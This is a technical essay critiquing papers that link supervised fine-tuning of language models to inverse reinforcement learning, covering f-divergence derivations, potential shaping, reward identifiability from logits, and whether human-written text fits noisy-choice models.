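*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for SFT in this way. Its Proposition 1 assumes deterministic text, no discounting and a "linear conjugate", meaning no penalty on the reward. One step in the appendix relies on the policy and the demonstrators behaving identically, which is true only at the solution, while an equivalence between objectives has to hold for every Q. The equivalence does hold for every Q, because a lemma by Garg and colleagues establishes that the expected reward plus entropy of Q's softmax policy is always the value of the starting state.

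Proposition 1 in *Generalist Reward Models* is a similar result for any model trained on next tokens, including in pretraining. Li and colleagues start from an offline objective that they take from IQ-Learn:

max over Q: Σ [Q(s,a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α)]

The expression in brackets is α log π(a|s), so the objective is already the log-likelihood, and the proof takes only a few lines. Everything specific to inverse reinforcement learning comes earlier, in the step that turns the min-max problem over reward and policy into a search over Q.

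Discounting would break the match with ordinary training. With a discount factor γ below 1, the same cancellation leaves a log-likelihood that weights the token at position t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, the token at position 500 would have less than 1% of the first token's weight.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the states being text. The lemmas in IQ-Learn show that it also works on average for a robot with random dynamics, where an unpenalised objective reduces to behaviour cloning. Yet IQ-Learn does much better than other imitation methods in simulated robotics. Given a single demonstration, it trained a humanoid to an average return of 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. GAIL, an earlier adversarial method, reached 233. In these experiments, Garg and colleagues added a penalty on the reward and let the program interact with the simulated environment. The equivalence with SFT leaves out both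 of these additions, which set their method apart from plain imitation.

### The version with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected the two kinds of training a year earlier, keeping the penalty. They start from a divergence between the policy and the demonstrators. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

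D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the KL divergence, the total variation distance and others. Each f has a convex conjugate, f*(g) = max over x of (xg − f(x)), which makes it possible to write the divergence as a maximum over functions g. In imitation learning, g turns out to be minus the reward.

The distributions here describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Wulfmeier and colleagues minimise the divergence between these distributions minus λ times the policy's entropy. After steps like those in IQ-Learn, this comes down to minimising

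E_E[f*(−r) + r − λ log π]

where π is the soft-optimal policy for r at temperature λ. The last term is the usual next-token loss, and the first two depend on the divergence. For the χ² divergence, f*(t) = t + t²/4, so the first two terms add up to r²/4. Written through a value function v and rescaled, the loss for one token is

−log π(a|s) + λ (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ v(s′))²

apart from a constant factor in the second term. The expression in brackets compares the values of successive states, which is why Wulfmeier and colleagues call it a temporal-difference term. It is also the reward divided by λ, so the loss favours policies that small rewards can explain. Setting λ to zero brings back ordinary next-token training.

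In tests on T5 and PaLM 2 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the IRL methods matched or beat maximum likelihood on task performance and produced more varied output.

They also point out that IRL matches the states a policy visits as well as its actions. For text, a state is the text so far, and its probability is a product of token probabilities. If the match is measured by the KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrators, matching states therefore only adds another sum of next-token divergences. For responses of T tokens, the combined objective gives the first token T times as much weight as the last. A perfect fit is the same with or without state matching, but a model that can't fit everything would concentrate on the early tokens.

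### Checking the derivation by Wang and colleagues

The derivation by Wang and colleagues follows the same route, except that it replaces the entropy with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model:

min over π: D_f(μ_π ‖ μ_E) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ_π and μ_E are the state–action distributions of the policy and the demonstrators. The first step rewrites the divergence using the conjugate f* and substitutes g = −r. This is correct as long as −r stays in the range where f* is finite, a restriction Wang and colleagues include at this point.

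Next they exchange the order of the minimum and the maximum, arguing that the objective is convex in the reward and concave in the policy. With more than one token, the objective is concave in the state–action distribution but not, in general, in the policy's probabilities. The exchange is still valid, and Garg and colleagues state the condition correctly.

The third step replaces the inner problem with its closed-form solution. The best policy for a given reward has an expected reward minus penalty of V(s_0), which leaves

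max over r: E_E[−f*(−r)] − V(s_0)

This is correct too. In writing it out, however, Wang and colleagues drop the restriction on r, and the next step needs it.

That step chooses the total variation distance, for which f(x) = ½|x − 1|, and sets f*(t) = t. The objective becomes E_E[r] − V(s_0). Substituting the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) + V(s_0) cancels the value of the prompt and leaves β E_E[log π] minus a constant, which is the SFT objective. (The printed formula has lost a β in front of log π_ref, but this term doesn't affect training.)

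But f*(t) = t holds only for t between −½ and ½. The conjugate f*(t) is the supremum of xt − ½|x − 1| over x. If t is above ½, this expression grows without limit as x increases. Between −½ and ½, it is largest at x = 1, where it equals t. Below −½, if we allow only non-negative ratios x, it is largest at x = 0, where it equals −½. Wang and colleagues cite the 2016 paper *f-GAN*, by Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, for the conjugates, but list t without a range in their own table. Garg and colleagues do state that the reward must lie between −½ and ½ for total variation.

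The bound on the reward can make a large difference. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, while the people who write the fine-tuning data choose them 80%, 5% and 15% of the time. If SFT fits the data perfectly, it reproduces the data's percentages. With β = 1, minimising the objective that Wang and colleagues start from, the total variation distance plus the KL penalty, instead gives about 40%, 37% and 22%. This policy scores 0.50 on that objective, which is better than the SFT solution's 0.89 because lower is better. Two bounded rewards can differ by at most 1, so the odds of A against B can change by at most a factor of e, but matching the data would require a factor of 40.

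In this example, the bound has no effect for β below about 0.27, so both methods produce the same policy. But fine-tuning data often contain only one response to each prompt. To match such data exactly, the model would have to give that response a probability of 1. No finite reward achieves this, so the bound affects the policy for every positive β.

There is a simple repair. If we drop the bound and keep the linear conjugate, the part of the problem that involves the reward is

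max over r: E_E[r] − E_π[r]

This is zero if the policy matches the demonstrators exactly. If it doesn't, some reward tells them apart, and multiplying that reward by a larger and larger number makes the expression as large as we like. The linear conjugate therefore stands for a constraint rather than a distance:

minimise β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to μ_π = μ_E

This is Ziebart's problem, except that it includes every feature and maximizes closeness to the reference model instead of entropy. Its dual is again maximum likelihood. SFT is therefore still a special case of learning an implicit reward, but the special case is exact matching, not total variation.

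The correction also explains why, as Wang and colleagues found, the KL term contributes nothing to the gradient of the SFT loss. They treated this as a defect of SFT that a smaller learning rate could offset. Under exact matching, only one policy satisfies the constraint, so it is the solution for every β and every reference model, and the KL term cannot change it. Whether a smaller learning rate helps would still have to be tested by experiment.

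Wang and colleagues also make an error in the alternative losses they derive from other divergences. The objective always contains −V(s_0), but their table keeps this term for the two KL divergences and omits it for Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, the two alternatives they tested. Without it, the χ² objective reaches its maximum when the reward of each demonstrated response is 2. If there is one demonstrated response per prompt, raising the prompt's value can achieve this maximum without changing the policy.

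### A bound that needs a different objective

Besides the equivalence, *Beyond Imitation* contains a theorem about how accurately one can recover a reward. For a policy π, let r̂(π) be the reward that maximises the IRL objective against it, and let r* be the reward at the solution. If the penalty ψ is μ-strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola, then

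‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

Here ρ_π and ρ_E measure how often the policy and the demonstrators take each action in each state. The paper interprets the result to mean that a reasonably accurate policy guarantees a reasonably accurate reward, and uses this to support extracting rewards from SFT models.

I don't think the theorem can do this. The equivalence with SFT requires no penalty, so μ is zero and the right-hand side is infinite. The left-hand side has no meaning either. Without a penalty, doubling a reward that favours the demonstrators always makes it favour them more, so no reward is the best response to an imperfect policy. Adding a strongly convex penalty satisfies the theorem's condition, but it changes the training objective, as the squared term of Wulfmeier and colleagues does, so the result is no longer SFT.

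The proof has a second problem, which would remain even if we gave up the connection to SFT. It assumes that the policy at the solution matches the demonstrators exactly. At the solution, the gradient of the penalty ψ equals the difference between the demonstrators' counts and the policy's. If that difference is zero, r* is the reward that minimises ψ. When ψ is ½ Σ r², that reward is zero everywhere, whatever the demonstrators did, and its soft-optimal policy picks tokens uniformly at random.

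With a real penalty, the policy at the solution only partly matches the demonstrators. If they write A, B and C 80%, 5% and 15% of the time and the penalty is ½ Σ r², that policy writes them about 46%, 26% and 28% of the time. A correct version of the inequality would measure the distance from this policy rather than from the demonstrators. It would also concern the reward r̂(π), which for this penalty is the difference between the demonstrators' counts and the policy's. Li, Vu and colleagues instead use the difference between the log-probabilities of two checkpoints of the model, so the evidence that their reward is useful has to come from their experiments.

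### What follows from a shared solution

The equivalence says that two objectives have the same solution. It doesn't show that the people who wrote the training text were maximising anything.

Fitting a line by least squares gives the same answer as maximum likelihood with normally distributed errors. This is a theorem that holds for any data, so it does not show that the errors in a particular dataset are normal. To find that out, one would have to look at the errors. Similarly, next-token training gives the same answer as IRL under the assumption that the people who wrote the text were soft-optimal for some reward. The two would also match on text written by a committee whose members had conflicting aims, or on a list of lottery numbers, so the match does not show that the assumption is true.

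The equivalence preserves a useful guarantee from feature matching. A policy that matches a demonstrator's features earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, for every reward that is linear in those features. With a feature for every possible step, every reward is linear in the features, so a perfect imitator earns the same average reward as its demonstrators on any reward. If they solve 60% of the problems in some collection, so does the imitator, whether or not the demonstrators were trying to solve them. For an imperfect imitator and a reward between 0 and 1 for the whole response, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrators' distributions of responses.

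This guarantee also sets a limit, because a perfect imitator gets no more reward than its demonstrators. Doing better requires changing the objective, for instance by sampling at a lower temperature or training on another reward, though either change can also make performance worse.

The correspondence between Q-functions and rewards also lets us compute a reward for each token from the logits, without further training. The same policy can result from different ways of dividing the same return among the tokens, so these token rewards are less definite than they look in the formula.

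### Language models as energy-based models

Ziebart's exponential formula is an example of an energy-based model, which assigns a score R(x,y) to each complete response and makes its probability proportional to exp(R(x,y)). (The energy is the score with its sign reversed.) Any function can serve as the score, but turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, and avoids this sum by normalising one token at a time.

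Normalising one step at a time can give different probabilities to routes with the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes begin on the same street. If a model chooses a direction at each junction according to the best route that remains, it gives both directions at the first junction a probability of 50%. The route that starts on its own street therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each.

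The soft Bellman equations solve this. They give the shared street a value log 2 higher than the other street's, because it leads to two good routes instead of one. The model therefore takes the shared street with probability two-thirds, and each route gets probability one-third. As in the earlier two-step example, choosing one step at a time reproduces the distribution over whole paths exactly.

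In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) develop this into a one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive and energy-based models, and identify it as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. Adding the soft value of the text that follows to each token's score converts an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, and subtracting that value reverses the conversion. They also show that supervised training of the two kinds of model is equivalent, and bound the error from distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. In their view, the correspondence helps explain how a model trained only to predict the next token can plan ahead, because giving the first token of a response the right probability requires taking into account all the responses that could begin with it.

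The correspondence is between functions, and it doesn't determine how much computation each one takes. Suppose the prompt is the product of two large primes, and a response scores highly if it lists the two primes, smaller first. Checking a response takes one multiplication, so the score is easy to compute. The corresponding autoregressive model has to put most of its probability on the correct first digit of the smaller prime before it has written anything. This requires it to have more or less factored the number already, which generally takes far more computation than the check. A network large enough to compute the score can therefore be much too small to compute the corresponding soft values.

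## Which reward the model is optimal for

Anyone who can run a language model can compute most of the reward that Wang and colleagues call unknown. If a policy π is soft-optimal at temperature α, then Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting this into the earlier formula r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Every reward for which π is soft-optimal has this form, and the converse also holds. Suppose we choose any number V(s) for each unfinished text s, set V to zero for finished texts, and use the formula to define a reward. The backward calculation from the proof that a reward always exists then shows that these numbers are the values for the new reward and that π is its soft-optimal policy. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward in that proof, α log π.

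Over a whole response y to a prompt x, the intermediate values cancel as before:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so once we choose α, the model's probabilities determine the difference in return between any two of those responses. If the model gives one response twice the probability of another, the first response's return is higher by 0.69α. V(x) can be anything, so we can't compare the model's reward for answering one question with its reward for answering another.

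### Spreading the return over the tokens

The formula leaves the rewards of single tokens largely undetermined. In the earlier two-step example, "blue" after "is" had a reward of 1 and everything else had a reward of 0, with α = 1. The values were 1.31 after "is" and 0.69 after "was". If we lower only the value after "is" by 1, the formula gives the rewards in the middle column below. The last column shows the reward log π.

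| Token | Original reward | Value after "is" lowered by 1 | log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0 | 1 | −0.43 |
| "was" | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |
| "blue" after "is" | 1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| "green" after "is" | 0 | −1 | −1.31 |
| Either color after "was" | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

All three rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, which begins with "is" 65% of the time. In each column, "is blue" earns exactly 1 more than any other continuation. But the original reward gives nothing until "blue", while the reward in the middle column is given at "is", and "blue" only avoids a penalty.

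The reward could be spread far more unevenly than this. We can choose any reward for every token in a response except the last, then set the last token's reward to keep the response's total the same. A wrong digit in the middle of a calculation could have a reward of −100 or +100 without changing the model's probabilities.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the leftover freedom by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The example has three unfinished texts (the prompt, "is" and "was"), six token rewards and three independent probabilities, so three values are free.

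### Potential shaping

The term V(s) − V(s′) is an example of potential shaping, which adds to the reward the difference in some function of the state between successive states. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 to give a learning program hints without changing which policies are optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The added reward is positive for climbing and negative for descending, so it sums to zero over a round trip. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the return of a path only through the potentials at its two ends.

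The potential of a finished text has to be zero. Otherwise, giving the finished text "was green" a potential of 5 would raise its return by 5 and make it the best response. Any token reward could then be turned into any other, because only one path leads to each text and its potential can be set to the accumulated difference between the two rewards along that path. Rafailov and colleagues omit this condition from the definition of equivalent rewards in their paper on Q-functions, although their derivation does set the value of a finished text to zero.

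An SFT model's log-probabilities are a shaped version of every reward in the family above, but the task reward need not be in that family. *Beyond Imitation* therefore goes too far when it uses the shaping formula to argue that these log-probabilities are "a shaped version of the task reward". A task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one belongs to the family only if the model gives all correct responses to a prompt the same probability. It does not belong if, for example, the model gives a short correct proof a higher probability than a rambling correct one.

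Li, Vu and colleagues make sounder use of shaping in the same paper, to train on token rewards without estimating V. They use REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that adjusts the probability of each token according to the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Leaving out V changes this sum by an amount that depends on the text so far but not on the token chosen, so the average adjustment stays the same. The way the reward is spread across tokens can still make training more or less noisy.

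### What different kinds of data leave open

According to a theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, summarised in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. In a single known environment, a hard-optimal policy is consistent with many more rewards. A policy that always writes "is blue" is hard-optimal whether the reward for "is blue" exceeds the reward for the alternatives by 0.01 or by 1,000. A soft-optimal policy reveals the margin, because it also writes the alternatives, at a rate that depends on how much worse they are.

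Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this difference in general and extend the analysis to other kinds of data. They assume unlimited data and a known temperature. For comparisons, they assume that people choose as in the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to the token decision process, their results come to the following:

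| Data | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal policy | A constant for each prompt, and the spread over tokens |
| Exact returns of whole responses | The spread over tokens |
| Comparisons of whole responses, including responses to different prompts | One constant for all prompts, and the spread over tokens |
| Comparisons of any two pieces of responses | Nothing |

Preference data for language models usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so they determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt, just as the policy does. Only judgements about pieces of responses can determine how the reward is divided among the steps of a response, and these judgements have to include comparisons of a single step with no step at all.

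Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is a problem only for some uses. Any reward in the family can be used to train another policy in the same environment, since all of them have the same optimal policies. But the ambiguity is a problem for finding the token where an answer went wrong, because different rewards in the family may place the error at different tokens.

### Other environments and other prompts

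Cao and colleagues also want the specific reward to predict what an agent would do if its circumstances changed. Suppose two writers have the rewards in the first two columns of the earlier table. Both begin with "is" 65% of the time, and nobody could tell them apart. Then the circumstances change so that everything after the first word counts half as much, and each writer adopts the best policy for the new situation. The writer with the original reward now begins with "is" 58% of the time, and the other does so 69% of the time.

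Observing behaviour in several environments narrows the family of possible rewards, because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and changing the discount factor or the transitions changes only the second part. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal policies for the same reward determine it up to a single constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another potential in the second gives the same new reward, an observer of both policies can't distinguish it from the original.

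A new prompt changes only where the text starts. It does not create a new environment in this sense, because the transition rule still appends the chosen token. Each new unfinished text has one more unknown reward than independent probabilities, so adding prompts never gives us enough probabilities to determine the rewards.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a single environment can be enough to identify the reward when tasks have a fixed length and the reward doesn't depend on the time step. But their theorem requires that the agent be able to reach every state after the same number of steps. This is impossible in text, because a five-token response can occur only at step five.

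Different prompts help narrow down the possible rewards if we assume that one simple rule, such as a reward for correctness, applies to every prompt. Ziebart and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they described every road with the same 22 features. The assumption and the data then narrow the possibilities together, and the assumption may be wrong.

Even a real change of environment would not reveal a trained model's reward. The theorem about two environments requires a policy that is optimal in each of them. People can adapt to a new environment, as when someone who pays by the word for a telegram writes differently than in a letter. A model with fixed parameters gives the same probabilities after the same text, whatever happens to that text next. If we treated it as soft-optimal in two sufficiently different environments anyway, the theorem would leave only the reward α log π,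 up to a constant. With that reward, V is zero everywhere, so the future makes no difference to the choice of a token. Cao and colleagues call such an agent myopic. Retraining the model for the second environment would require a reward, which is what we were trying to find.

### Why the logits don't settle it

In their work on endogenous rewards, Li and colleagues take the logits as Q-values. This appears to remove the freedom to choose V(s), because V(s) is then the log-sum-exp of the logits (log Σ exp(logit) at α = 1), which a program can compute for any text.

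The data don't determine the logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 12 and 11. The log-sum-exp is 2.31 in the first case and 12.31 in the second. Moving from the first to the second raises the reward of whichever token comes next by 10 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 10. The training loss is the same in both cases. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that token minus the data's. These differences sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the gradient doesn't favor moving all the logits up or down together. A real network has particular logits, but their overall level is a by-product of its initialization and of how its parameters changed while it learned the probabilities.

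Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, ran into this problem when designing a method to fine-tune language models with Q-learning, which trains a network's outputs to satisfy a Bellman equation. They considered what should happen if every reward is zero. The reference model is then already optimal for the KL-regularised objective, so training should leave it alone. But if one uses its logits as the starting Q-values, the loss at each token before the last is

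β² (V_ref(s′) − V_ref(s))²

where V_ref is the log-sum-exp of the reference model's logits. This is zero only if the log-sum-exp stays the same from one token to the next. Otherwise training would start changing the logits to correct their overall level, and could spoil the policy on the way. Clavier and colleagues avoid this by training on the difference between the new logits and the reference logits, with a matching correction to the values. That correction is itself a form of potential shaping. With zero reward, the loss at the starting point is then zero too.

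### The test by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues allow for the shift with a constant C(s) for each state. When they use the log-sum-exp to estimate V(s), they get V(s) + C(s), so they need to assume that C usually differs less between states than V does. They call this the Value-Dominance Assumption. If one state's value is higher by 3 and C differs by less than 3, the log-sum-exp ranks the two states correctly.

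This fits badly with their Assumption 1, which sets V to zero in every state after the prompt. All the differences in log-sum-exp between those states would then come from C at the start of fine-tuning. For the Value-Dominance Assumption to hold afterwards, fine-tuning would have to make most of the differences come from V instead.

They tested the assumption indirectly, by checking whether different models rank states in the same order. They split UltraChat-200k, a dataset of example conversations, into four parts and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B on each. They also included Llama-3-Instruct, which has the same pretraining but different fine-tuning data, and Zephyr, which has different pretraining but similar fine-tuning data. They sampled one solution to each mathematics problem in MATH-500 and divided it into steps. For each model, they computed the log-sum-exp of the logits at the end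 of every step and ranked the steps by this value.

Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was close to 1 among the four fine-tuned models and positive for every other pair. Zephyr agreed much more with Llama-3-Instruct than with the four models trained on UltraChat, although Zephyr's training had also used UltraChat. Wang and colleagues conclude that the logits behave like values and that this confirms their assumption.

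The agreement among the four models is weak evidence for that. Suppose someone had added an arbitrary constant C(s) to all the logits after each text s in the original Llama-3-8B. Its predictions would have been the same, but the four fine-tuned models would have inherited the constants, which would have made their rankings similar. A shared C(s) therefore explains a correlation near 1 as well as a shared V(s) does.

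Zephyr is the more interesting case because it can't have inherited its constants from Llama-3. Some common cause must make the log-sum-exp rise and fall on similar steps in both families. That cause might be the quality of the reasoning so far, or something more mundane, such as the length of the text, whether the step ends in a formula, or how predictable the next token is. The test can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure the quality of the steps.

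Because MATH-500 has reference answers, a more direct test would be to sample many continuations from each step, count how many reach the right answer, and check whether the log-sum-exp predicts that fraction, which measures the step's value for correctness. A good result would be a useful discovery about the logits of those networks, but it wouldn't follow from their being soft-optimal. Another network with the same probabilities but different constants added to its logits could fail the test.

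The same objection applies to a training curve from Wang and colleagues. During SFT, the log-sum-exp at the first response token rose quickly and then levelled off. When they trained checkpoints from several points in SFT further with DPO, performance followed a similar trend. They infer that SFT had brought the implicit reward into a reasonable range by step 150. But many things change quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and the log-sum-exp at one position can rise without any change in what the model would write.

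### A claim that the reward is unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *LC-ERD*, a method for improving a model's reasoning with rewards drawn from its own outputs. They accept that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by potential shaping, but argue that this ambiguity does not arise for language models, because having to normalise probabilities over the vocabulary at every step fixes the potential. They conclude that the reward recovered from the logits is "the unique minimal-norm reward that satisfies the data observations".

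Normalisation doesn't fix the level of the logits, because softmax produces probabilities that sum to one whatever that level is. The logits determine the log-sum-exp, as Chen and colleagues note, but many sets of logits fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues also conclude that training makes the recovered reward converge to the one that generated the corpus. This would require training to determine the level of the logits, and the corpus to have come from a reward in the first place.

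Imposing a minimal-norm condition would select a single reward. In the two-step example, the sum of the six squared token rewards is smallest when the rewards are 0.17 for "is" and −0.17 for "was", then 0.58 for "blue" and −0.42 for "green" after "is", and −0.08 for either color after "was". "Is blue" still earns 1 more than any other continuation. But this reward differs from both log π and the reward we started with, which was 1 for "blue" and 0 for everything else. Reading a reward from the logits gives the minimal-norm reward only if the logits happen to have the right level in every state.

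The condition also depends on how we measure size. If we weight each squared reward by how often the policy produces that token, the reward for "blue" after "is" drops from 0.58 to 0.40. If we instead minimise the number of nonzero rewards, we get the original reward back, but only because the example started with a single nonzero reward. When we minimise squares, we assume that the true reward is small and spread over many tokens. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is instead large and concentrated on a few tokens.

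Choosing one reward from the family for convenience can still be sensible. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent and searches among them for the one that minimizes an objective meant to make the reward easier for people to understand. This procedure doesn't require the chosen reward to be the true one.

The experiments in *LC-ERD* don't test the uniqueness claim. Chen and colleagues start with the reward from the logits, α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′), where γ is a discount factor, and add a shaping term whose potential also contains V. The two copies of V cancel, which leaves α log π plus a term for how far the model being trained is from a consensus of its successful solutions. The reward they train on would therefore be the same whatever the level of the base model's logits.

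## Whether the authors of the training text fit the theory

A reward computed from a model's probabilities can be a guide to quality only if the people who wrote the training text tended to write better things more often. Theorists usually assume something more exact, the noisy-choice model:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)/α), summing over all possible responses y′

Here r is what the author wants, and α is how erratically they pursue it. This is the soft-optimal policy again, with a whole response as one action. Every language model fits the formula for some r, but people might not fit it for any reward worth having. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that noisy choice explains human behaviour on various datasets better than earlier assumptions did.

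### What noisy choice rules out

The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes, but only if the best response is the most common one and worse mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If 55% of people who name the capital of Australia write "Sydney" and 45% write "Canberra", the model implies that these people value "Sydney" more, by 0.2α. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

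The theory also assumes that authors choose among all possible responses. Suppose someone can answer a question with "Yes" or with any of 1,000 equally good essays. If all 1,001 responses have the same reward, a noisy chooser writes an essay 99.9% of the time. If real people write "Yes" half the time, we have to conclude that its reward for them is 6.9α higher than that of any essay. A simpler explanation is that they never considered most of the essays. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied what happens when reward inference is wrong about which options people choose from, and found that in some cases this makes the inferred reward badly wrong.

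The best argument for the model doesn't depend on how individual authors choose. People revise their drafts, editors reject bad ones, and readers copy what they like. Suppose first drafts have frequencies p_0(y), and each round of copying multiplies the number of copies of y by exp(c q(y)), where q is quality. After n rounds the frequencies are

p_n(y) ∝ p_0(y) exp(n c q(y))

This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with the first drafts as the reference model and β = 1/(nc). A corpus could therefore reflect quality even if every author wrote at random.

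The first drafts still matter, though. If a misconception starts out 50 times as common as the correct explanation, and the correct explanation gains 10% on it in every round, the correct explanation needs about 41 rounds to catch up. Also, q measures whatever makes people copy a text, which isn't always quality. Cookie notices and software licences, for example, are common on the web for other reasons. Developers usually remove duplicates from pretraining data, which gets rid of much of this boilerplate but also discards evidence about which texts people thought worth copying. Selection gives us some reason to expect good text to be common, especially where readers can easily check it, but it doesn't establish an exact exponential relationship between frequency and quality.

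### Separating preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't reveal both what authors want and how they go wrong. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

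Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. They then give three explanations of a person's behaviour that are simple but useless:

- The person follows a fixed policy and wants nothing, so the reward is zero everywhere.
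- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

A program can compute the person's policy from any correct explanation of the person by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of these three explanations, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

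The proof uses deterministic policies. For a policy that randomises, the reward α log π corresponds to the second explanation, because it rewards whatever the people who wrote the training text happen to do. This reward is a sensible account of what they want only if they really were noisy choosers.

Reversing the sign of the reward causes more trouble. Replacing R with −R and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program. An author who wants to be right and usually succeeds is therefore about as simple as one who wants to be wrong and usually fails. Watching the author in other environments narrows down the reward of a soft-optimal agent, but it doesn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy we adopt to serve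 a person whose reward could be anything, some reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. A reasonable explanation would have to include, for instance, the reason irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest available if it describes how the behaviour actually comes about. The same reasoning would count against physics, since a "law" that lists every event in history can be made from the true laws with a few extra instructions.

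The problem with the sign remains despite this objection. Two rewards with opposite signs favor opposite actions when we train a new policy on them, whereas two physical theories that differ by a double negation make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which theory we use. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do. A reward could therefore score very well on a predictive measure like the one by MacDermott and colleagues and still be the wrong one to pursue.

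Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Text may be better evidence than most behaviour because it contains many corrections, apologies and book reviews. If we assume that people usually mean it when they call something a mistake, a corpus contains evidence about which common statements are errors. A model trained on it might often answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, yet write that many people wrongly believe this when asked about common mistakes in geography. The log-probability of "Sydney" as an answer to the first question doesn't take the model's answer to the second into account.

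### When the theory is slightly wrong

Hardly anyone thinks the noisy-choice model is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless, meaning that with unlimited data the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one.

If we treat each response as a single action that always has positive probability, the condition is only that the best response to every prompt is also the most common. The exact frequencies don't matter. If each token is an action instead, the condition is harder to meet, even for perfectly soft-optimal authors, because they may favour a first word that leads to many fairly good endings over one that leads to the single best ending.

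Getting the whole ordering of policies right is much more demanding. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-choice model guarantees this only if its only error is in the temperature. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Noisy choosers with α = 1 would write them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the actual authors write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the inferred rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which put the three responses in the right order.

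A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time is better by the true reward than one that always gives the middle response, 1.10 to 1.00, but worse by the inferred reward, −1.32 to −1.20. Few people would deploy either policy, but reinforcement learning makes trade-offs like this all the time, because raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others.

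Assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ordering. But the constant matters in fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

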